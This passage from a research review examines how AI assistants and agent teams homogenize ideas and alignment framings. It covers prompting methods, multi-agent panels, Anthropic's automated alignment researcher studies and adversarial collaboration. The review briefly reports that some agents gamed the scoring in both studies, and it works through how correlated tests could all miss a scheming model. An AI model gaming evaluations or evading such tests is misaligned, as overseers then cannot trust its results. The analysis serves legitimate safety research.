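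When each session took on the persona of a famous fitness entrepreneur, the total rose to 164. When each took on an ordinary person drawn at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it rose to 208, matching the total for people. Deng and colleagues think famous innovators work less well because they appear together in the model's training data, so their personas start close to one another. They think a persona only changes where a session starts and doesn't give the model that person's talent. The advantage of ordinary personas was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

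Personas had a side effect. A session that began as the retired politician kept returning to the retired politician's concerns, and added new categories about 15% more slowly than a session with no persona. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, and they reduced it by splitting the work into steps:

1. The model lists short titles for its ideas.
2. It revises the titles to make them bolder and more different from each other.
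3. It expands the revised titles into full ideas.

Deng and colleagues compared 83 people with 83 model sessions under each condition. Using personas and this procedure together, the model covered 240 combinations, against 196 for people working normally. People who followed the same steps did no better, covering 184. Part of the model's gain may have come from writing all ten ideas at once, because the procedure added less to personas when the model wrote its ideas one by one. The study did not measure the quality of the ideas.

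*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compares a wider range of methods, using each to ask GPT-4o for products that students might buy. Higher figures mean more variety.

| How the ideas were produced | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| A random persona for each session | 0.757 |
| A student picks the problem, the model solves it | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint for each session | 0.735 |
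| Titles first, then revise, then expand | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Plain request for a long list | 0.679 |
| Make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| One idea from each fresh session | 0.452 |

The bottom two rows matter most for researchers. Asking again in a fresh session was the worst method in the table, even though it feels like getting a second opinion. Asking the model to be bolder also backfired, because it kept making products bold in the same way, by adding scents. A researcher who asks an assistant for "a radical reframing" may likewise get the same one as everyone else who asks. The sonnets did little, so the variation probably has to be relevant to the task. For an alignment question, a researcher might ask how a locksmith, an auditor or a parent would describe the difficulty.

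### Planning the range first

A user can also have the model lay out the range of possible answers before it writes any. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) compared methods of this kind on stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. They generated 150 answers at a time from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

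Their cheapest method added one sentence to the prompt, asking for an answer that would stand out from others the model might give to the same task. This raised the average distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and raised automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. It used about a tenth more tokens (the units of text that companies charge for).

Asking the model to plan first worked better. It named five broad directions for the task, then wrote 30 answers in each, and every request still included the sentence about standing out. The average distance rose by 0.13 for Gemini, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude. The most effective alternative with GPT-5.4 was to show the model three of its earlier answers and ask for something different. This gave the same gain as planning but used 3.7 times as many tokens as a plain request, while planning used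 1.6 times as many.

Showing every session the same three examples to avoid did much worse than planning. The answers moved away from the examples but covered fewer kinds of idea. A funder that circulated a list of overused framings to avoid could have the same problem, because applicants might all switch to the next most obvious one.

Software scored the quality of the answers in this experiment, and no person judged them. For slogans, the software mainly checked whether phrases were repetitive. A machine judge gave similar results. An argument about AI safety can be fluent and original but still wrong, and scores of this kind would not show the error.

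Planning is the easiest method to adapt to framings, because its first step can ask for problem statements instead of directions. A researcher could ask the assistant for five short problem statements that describe the difficulty and what would count as success, without proposing solutions. She could then have it replace any two that share a measure of success, and develop each remaining statement in a separate session. Nobody has tested this on alignment questions, but it should at least prevent the most common disappointment, a list of "framings" that are actually methods.

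### Spreading suggestions across a community

Each of these methods widens the range of suggestions one user sees, but if sixty researchers use the same method, each may get a varied list and still pick the same item as everyone else. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tried to prevent this with DivAlign, a system that chooses suggestions for a whole community at once.

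They first confirmed the problem by giving a model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asking for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers got effectively the same direction, which for both pairs was measuring uncertainty in the analysis of medical images. But swapping suggestions at random would not help, because directions suited their intended researchers much better (0.765 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the others (0.594).

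DivAlign builds a detailed profile of each researcher from recent papers and generates five directions for that person. A model then scores each direction on whether the researcher could carry it out, could defend it to experts and would learn something from it. The average of these scores is the fit, A. The system assigns directions one at a time, always choosing the researcher and direction with the highest value of

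$$A - 0.2\rho$$

where ρ is the direction's similarity to the closest one already assigned. Say a researcher's best direction has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.7 to something a colleague has received. Its value is 0.66. Her second-best has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4, which gives 0.70, so she gets that one.

With 95 researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell to 0.608, from 0.663 when everyone received their best-fitting direction. The average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. Sixteen AI researchers compared small sets of directions without knowing their source, and chose DivAlign's more often than a simple prompt's for range, distinctness and quality.

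The small loss of fit is less impressive than it sounds. Fit stayed between 0.767 and 0.774 under nearly every method Xu and colleagues used to choose among the five candidates, including a crude count of shared words. The candidates for each person seem to have been about equally suitable, so passing over the top one would barely reduce fit. The same model also wrote and scored the directions, and the human judges could not assess fit.

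DivAlign has a more basic limitation for framings, because it suggests work that a researcher's past papers have prepared her to do and defend. Someone who has spent five years measuring deception will get a direction that differs from her colleagues' but probably still involves measuring deception. The system also needs someone to see everyone's suggestions. A training programme could do that for its participants, but an assistant that answers each user privately cannot.

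Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions became more alike as the community grew. A stronger model wrote directions that were more alike than a weaker model's, although DivAlign's selection removed most of the difference. Both findings should worry a growing field.

### Panels of agents

Some tools have a panel of AI agents with different roles debate a question and report back. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on more than 10,000 research proposals and found that the discussion itself often removes the variety of ideas that could supply rival framings.

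They had groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, discuss a topic for several rounds and write one proposal. They ran each arrangement 50 times on each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different ideas in a set, much like the "equally full categories" behind idea entropy. When two sets were compared, the one with the higher score was also the one human experts judged more diverse 87% of the time.

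Groups in which every agent played an early-career researcher scored 8.08. Groups of experts from different disciplines scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements. Groups with a senior leader scored about as low as agents with no roles. Groups that mixed senior and junior agents scored in between.

When all the agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones. The collapse in variety came from combining expertise with a hierarchy or fixed roles, which gave the other agents someone to defer to. Chen and colleagues think the agents treated agreement as a sign of being right.

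Larger groups produced barely more distinct ideas. The score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which works out at totals of 3.1 and 3.3. Dense communication, in which everyone sees everything, also sped up agreement, as it does among the simulated scientists in Zollman's model.

Two changes to the discussion preserved more variety. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's began with the widest range. Splitting agents into subgroups kept constructive criticism at its highest and steadiest level in the second half of the discussion. The benefit depended on the model. With o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, though the personas also differed in that comparison. GPT-5.1 produced much the same narrow range of ideas under every arrangement.

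The least varied groups also wrote the proposals that a model judged best, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the most varied. A researcher who wants one solid proposal might reasonably accept less variety for a higher score, but a field that wants to keep several framings alive shouldn't, especially as the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself, which may have given conventional proposals higher scores. Unlike the nine agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on weak-to-strong supervision, these agents ran no experiments, so no experimental result could show them that they had agreed on a mistake.

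Asking an AI assistant for framings in separate sessions, each with a different starting point, seems to avoid two problems, provided nobody merges the answers too early. Fresh sessions are independent, but without different starting points they all begin from the same place. A panel with assigned roles begins from different places, but the roles then talk each other into agreement.

### New ideas in the same territory

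Even with better prompts, different models may all produce similar ideas. In *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five models from different developers answered 81 design problems, each worded seven ways, under 25 kinds of prompt. Most of the prompts followed methods that designers use to get past their first ideas.

Prompts based on these methods made the ideas more novel than plain requests did. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas mostly beat elaborate procedures. One of the better tactics was to have the model sort its ideas into categories and then look outside them. Adding a surprising adjective to the problem statement also made the ideas more unusual.

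Yet the five models' answers stayed close together and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues defined novelty as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produce, so a model can score well by moving away from its usual answers, even if every other model moves in the same direction. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* describes something similar for eccentric personas, including Martians. These personas made the model's ideas less like people's, but the ideas still clustered.

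An assistant asked to restate the alignment problem will therefore probably draw on framings that people have already written about at length. These can still be new to the researcher, which is often enough, since a newcomer who knows only one framing gains a lot from hearing about three others. But these experiments give little reason to expect a prompt to produce a framing that nobody has yet described.

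### Objections on request

A researcher who wants to keep her framing but test it can ask the assistant to attack it. Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates to argue against the group for the same purpose. But arguments from someone who is only playing a part may not change anyone's mind.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared sincere dissenters with several versions of an appointed devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters led the rest of the group to think of more and better solutions than any version of the advocate did. In a companion paper, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had done their duty by listening to the other side.

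An assistant that objects on request is an appointed devil's advocate. The user knows it would argue the opposite case just as readily. Based on Nemeth's evidence, a researcher who asks for objections could end up more attached to her framing than before.

Trials with AI are somewhat more encouraging. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups a recommendation from one AI system and had a language model argue against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found signs that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the language model had challenged it, usually without feeling much more burdened. But the groups' decision had a right answer, and the language model was challenging a machine's advice. The result may not apply to a researcher's own view of what makes alignment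 hard, because that view has no known right answer to check it against and she may have built a career on it.

An assistant can avoid part of the problem by pointing to sincere dissenters instead of imitating one. The researcher with the training method could ask who has argued in print that such methods are dangerous, then read the best case made by people who believe it. She has to check that the sources exist and that the assistant has described them accurately.

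### What developers ask of their assistants

A researcher who never asks for another framing will see one only if the assistant volunteers it. In the constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives where they are relevant, being wary of promoting its own views and encouraging independent thinking. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them slightly could make a whole society's views more alike.

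OpenAI addresses similar issues in its Model Spec. It wants its models to help users reach their own conclusions, describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, and give each view attention in proportion to the evidence for it.

Both companies have therefore accepted the general principle, but an assistant could follow either document and still never mention a second framing. Someone who asks how to reduce deception has asked a technical question, and a competent answer doesn't look like taking sides. The model has to judge whether the question involves a dispute about framing, and it does so using the same training that favours the common view. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and aren't evidence of how often the models behave that way. A useful test would put ordinary alignment questions to several assistants and count how often they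 mention, unprompted, that some researchers would pose the problem differently.

If developers had an assistant always offer an alternative framing, it would probably end each answer with a token sentence or two that users learn to skip. Weak alternatives may even do harm by making the original framing look stronger. A researcher can guard against this by asking the assistant what she would do differently next month if the alternative were right. If it can't name an experiment or decision that would change, the alternative only restates the original framing in different words.

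### What alternatives cost the reader

Extra answers cost little to generate, even at 3.7 times the usual number of tokens, but they take a long time to read. At two minutes each, the 150 answers in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' sets would take five hours. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that when the pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the closest AI idea fell only from 0.546 to 0.478. For the hardest idea to match, it fell from 0.762 to 0.711. Reading ten times as many ideas would improve coverage modestly and still miss some of what people thought of. Framings take much longer to assess than products, so three or four that differ in what counts as success are more useful than a long list.

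Unusual ideas also tend to be worse. In the same research, the more a student's idea differed from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less interested customers were in buying it. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth for customer interest. An assistant's default framing may likewise be the default for good reasons. It is a mistake for a researcher to accept or abandon it merely because it is common.

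A harder problem is false balance, where an assistant gives two framings equal space although the evidence clearly favours one. Chen and colleagues warn that low diversity is appropriate on questions with firm answers, as in much of physics, and that pressure for more may lead a model to make things up. In alignment, few questions about framing have firm answers, but some factual questions do. An assistant misleads its user if it presents "the model never deceives anyone" as one perspective among several after experiments have shown the model deceiving people.

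It helps to ask for alternative framings first, without any ranking, so that the common framing doesn't crowd out the rest. The researcher can then ask separately what evidence supports each one, what evidence counts against it, and where nobody has looked. For a dispute like the one between Adversaria and Basinland, much of the answer will be that nobody has looked, and an assistant that says so is more useful than one that picks a winner or declares a draw.

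## Giving AI research agents different starting points

AI agents can now do much of the research themselves, rather than only suggest framings for a researcher to consider. They propose a method, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Anthropic calls an agent that does this for alignment problems an automated alignment researcher. A company can run many copies of one model in parallel, but the copies tend to produce the same ideas, so a team of agents could use a lot of computing power on a narrow search.

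Giving each agent a different starting point might prevent that. Anthropic published two tests of the idea in 2026, and they disagree. In April, Wen and colleagues reported that different starting points kept a team's ideas varied and greatly improved its results. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that the extra variety soon disappeared and the results were no better. (The August study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its lead author is not the Chen who studied panels of agents.)

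### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns only from a weaker one. In their main experiment, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters and the strong student about four billion. The agents had the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong, but not the true labels.

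The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy if trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75.

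Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also check their test score without limit, so 0.97 is probably an overestimate.

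Each of these nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents then chose their own ideas and posted their findings and code for the others to read.

A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. They soon converged on a few families of method, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Their idea entropy fell sharply, while the directed team's did not. The undirected team still scored a little below 0.69, almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

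The difference is large, but it comes from one team of each kind. Agents in a team build on each other's results, so nine agents are closer to one trial than to nine independent trials. If an undirected agent had happened to find a better method early, its whole team might have finished much higher.

### Vague directions and detailed plans

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and more sampling and debate only partly corrected that. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents committed to them kept using computing power on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

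An evolutionary search program, which selects and alters ideas according to their scores, can force variety mechanically by favouring neglected directions. But the score is its only information about how an idea performed, so it may abandon a whole direction when a good method fails because of one badly chosen setting. An agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and try again.

These lessons come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale, but they suggest why vague directions might work. An agent told to use interpretability tools can drop its first idea and try ten others while still following its direction, but an agent given one detailed plan has no other ideas to try within its direction if the plan fails.

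### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The team's best method on chat also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94. It worked less well on code, where it scored 0.47, about double the researchers' result. The team's second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up, it had scored 0.78 on chat, well below the record of 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the best method would have helped. It shows that a varied search on one dataset can still produce ideas that depend on that dataset.

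### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten problems, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, power seeking, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small model to behave better. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

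Chen and colleagues measured success on each problem with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score only 20%, so the agents had to improve on all of them to score well.

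The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which human researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. In both studies some agents gamed the scoring, and the experimenters excluded the cases they caught.

The agents did not explore widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic says the agents mostly converged on methods the research literature already favoured. On jailbreaks, though, they switched from training on good examples to preference optimisation when the latter performed better.

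Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. Within a run, variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score rose. This pattern is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the best score so far can never fall. On average, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Early exploration may have helped, or the easy gains may have come first.

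The experiments with human ideas are more informative. In 30 runs, all five agents in a team started from the same idea, supplied by a researcher. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Because each guided team shared one idea, this comparison tests human direction rather than variety.

Chen and colleagues tested how starting ideas affect the variety of methods by running three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea that all five agents shared, and some had a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas produced more variety at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families of methods against 2.8. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.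 The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

### Requiring each method to be novel

A laboratory can also require variety throughout a run. In further runs on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if another model searched the literature and then rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Agents could submit any number of proposals.

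The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. A rise was almost inevitable, since the filter rejected anything the judge found predictable. The benchmark results are more interesting, because the run with the filter scored higher than the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking.

The results were mixed under Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the outcome. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking. On sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, even though it had scored higher on the benchmarks. With one filtered run for each problem, this shows that a search restricted to novel methods can still find effective ones, but not that novel methods tend to be safer.

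### Why the studies disagree

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a team | Nine | Five |
| Different starting points | Vague directions | Five detailed human ideas |
| What agents shared | Findings and code | Findings, code and a literature survey |
| Teams compared | One of each kind | Seven of each kind, on jailbreaks |
| Variety | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Score | Much higher | No better |

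Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Wen and colleagues found that the published weak-to-strong supervision methods they tried worked poorly, so an agent had little to gain by following the literature. For sycophancy and jailbreaks, the literature already contained strong methods. We would expect this pattern from Kitcher's argument, because spreading people across options helps less when one option is clearly better.

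Chen and colleagues have some evidence of how much the choice of method family matters. In one sycophancy run, they allowed agents to use only ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents proposed more methods than in any other run in the comparison but closed at most 4.5% of the gap. They reached 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restriction. A team loses little by converging on a good family, but trying more variations can't make up for being stuck in a poor one. Although these were single runs on one problem, they suggest that different starting points are most valuable when nobody knows which family is good, because they protect against the whole team getting stuck in a poor one.

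The human ideas may also have been too similar to what the agents would have tried anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The model judges scored the human ideas' novelty at 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners. Researchers who have read the same papers as the agents may not add much variety.

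Shared reading could also have led the August teams to converge. Before each run, four other agents wrote a survey of existing methods, and every team read it, including the teams with five human ideas. An agent might start with its own idea, then find a better-documented method in the survey and a higher-scoring one on the leaderboard.

Similarly, in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a study outside alignment, agents began by exploring different machine-learning designs, but a shared leaderboard led them to converge on the same one. A measure of design variety fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 when instructions to keep some effort for diverse designs led the agents to explore again.

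A leaderboard can't fully explain why agents converge, since Wen and colleagues' directed agents shared their findings without converging. The survey is a more plausible cause, but removing it might hurt performance. On sycophancy, agents with the survey but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap, while agents with neither closed 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents shared results cut the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against limiting communication to preserve variety. But each comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these differences.

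The starting points also differed in how tightly they constrained the agents. Chen and colleagues told each guided agent to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve it, but to leave it if another mechanism clearly worked better. Wen and colleagues' agents were also free to leave their directions, but a vague direction is harder to abandon because one bad result doesn't refute it. Neither study required an agent to stay with a direction for a set number of experiments, which would be the closest equivalent to the transient diversity that Zollman recommends.

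A single experiment could separate several of these explanations. Teams would get either vague directions or detailed ideas, with or without a shared survey, and work on a problem with no established solution. Seven teams in each of the four conditions would make 28 runs. At the August study's rate of about $4 per agent-hour, model fees would total roughly $27,000, plus GPU costs.

### Gains that disappear on other tests

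Variety might also have a benefit that doesn't show up in the scores agents are trying to raise. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on four tasks, none of them an alignment problem. The agents repeatedly edited a program for training or prompting a language model and kept any edit that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, they continued to change different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on independent tests.

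He and colleagues then changed the loop so that the system favoured kinds of edit that had recently been rare, rejected any edit that closely resembled an earlier one, and returned to an earlier version of the program when a separate test suggested that the gains weren't real. Together, these changes prevented 69% of the loss of variety. The share of the agents' gains that held up on data no part of the system had used rose by 84%, and the agents' own score improved about as fast as before.

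Returning to earlier versions directly removes false gains, so variety can't explain the whole result. But the result is a reason not to judge variety only by the score that agents are optimizing. Chen and colleagues compared their teams with one idea, five ideas and none in this way, so their comparison would not have shown whether the teams with five ideas found methods that worked better elsewhere.

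### One measure of success

Both Anthropic studies used outcome-gradable tasks, which a computer can score against a fixed measure. The different starting points therefore led to different methods within a single framing. The human researchers in the August study also received the benchmarks and rules in advance, so anyone who thought the benchmarks missed the real danger had no way to propose that as an idea.

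Using several tests at once mattered a great deal, even though using several starting ideas did not. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and worsened the result on a third. Three larger teams, each scored on a different jailbreak benchmark, all improved on their own benchmarks, but on average their best methods barely changed the results on the others.

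A fixed measure can also settle a dispute about values before the research begins. In another experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Their highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but a rule set in advance disqualified it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best eligible submission scored 21.6. People who disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for safety would disagree about which model was better, but the agents had to accept the researchers' answer.

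### Research that nobody can score automatically

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when no such measure exists. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are still easy to supervise. The hard ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

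One such task is deciding how much can be learned about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small, safe one. Another is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough. An agent can count how many families of methods a team has tried, but there is no reliable score for whether the team has neglected an important framing.

Bowkis and colleagues also explain why that neglect could be dangerous. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a new model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could make all ten wrong.

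An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that before any tests, the chance that a model is scheming is 50%. Each of ten tests has a 50% chance of catching a scheming model and never flags a model that isn't scheming. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case none of them could catch a scheming model. After the same ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is 17%. Passing a hundred more tests built on the theory would leave it at 17%, but passing one equally good test that doesn't depend on the theory would cut it to 9%.

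This may be the strongest reason to give agents different framings, and it does not depend on whether variety raises a benchmark score. But different starting points would address only part of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to shared assumptions in the research, shared biases among human reviewers, and agents' shared weights and training data. Telling nine copies of Claude to start from different theories might help with the assumptions, but the copies would still have the same weights and training data. A laboratory could use models from several companies, although those models often give similar answers too.

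People now set the measures, and agents try to improve scores on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own concepts and measures later, while people act more like a funding body that judges the results. A flaw in one agent's measure would then spread to all the research that relied on it. Chen and colleagues accept this concern about hard-to-supervise work, but describe their own task as comparatively safe because they can use benchmarks to determine whether a method works. That answer is reasonable for sycophancy, but benchmarks can't settle a dispute over what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and have not shown how often such errors would get past reviewers.

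Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that is finished, so experts know how it turned out, but too recent to appear in the agents' training data. A laboratory could adapt this to framings by choosing a problem that researchers solved only after restating it. It would give teams of agents the material available before the restatement, start each team from a different account of the difficulty, and see whether any of them arrived at the researchers' new framing. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, while paying three experts $150 an hour to assess the results for a day would cost $3,600.

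## Adversarial collaboration between schools of thought

If teams of AI agents started from rival framings and reached different conclusions, someone would have to decide between them. When human researchers disagree in this way, usually one side publishes an experiment, the other publishes a critique, and the first side replies. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents instead run a test together, under rules they accepted beforehand.

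Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published the best-known set of rules after trying an earlier version on a dispute of their own. They thought the method was new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988. Their protocol has eight points:

1. Someone who wants to attack a rival's paper proposes joint research instead. If the disagreement runs deep, the two sides ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
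2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records all this.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the study includes a replication that both accept.
4. They assume the first study won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more experiment.
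5. They agree in advance to publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

Recording the predictions is probably the most important part, because without a record, either side can decide after an unwelcome result that its theory had implied it all along.

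### How Kahneman and Hertwig's dispute ended

Their dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and, as a student, studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman thought people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than an ordinary one.

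Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording of the Linda problem led people to make a mistake. When asked how many of 100 people like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some may count everyone in either group, as they would with "friends and colleagues". Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread, and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

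Each participant estimated only one of the quantities below. The mistake appears when the average estimate for a combined description is clearly higher than the average for bank tellers.

| Description | One extra category | No extra categories | Five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

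In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many of the 100 were high school teachers. Kahneman's prediction was right. Hertwig then proposed removing the teacher category, and his prediction came true. Kahneman responded by adding five categories and asking people to rank them, and the mistake returned. Nobody had expected the extra categories to matter.

Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always judge by resemblance. But Kahneman thought two of the experiments had conclusively refuted the wording explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out.

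Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, they found the mistake with Linda but not with James, the other character in the original study, and found no support for the wording explanation. The collaboration hadn't ended the dispute, but it had given other researchers a precise experiment to repeat.

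### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, tried adversarial collaboration on a question that is much harder to test, how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It began with a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

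FRI then ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The two camps disagreed about the size of a risk, which is different from disagreeing about what the alignment problem is. But one camp included AI safety researchers, and much of the argument was about how hard alignment would be.

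Each camp had eleven members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. For the concerned camp, Rosenberg and colleagues chose AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found them partly through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

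An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

Participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Each also had a fortnightly video call with a member of the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. If those figures are typical, the participants spent about 1,200 hours in total.

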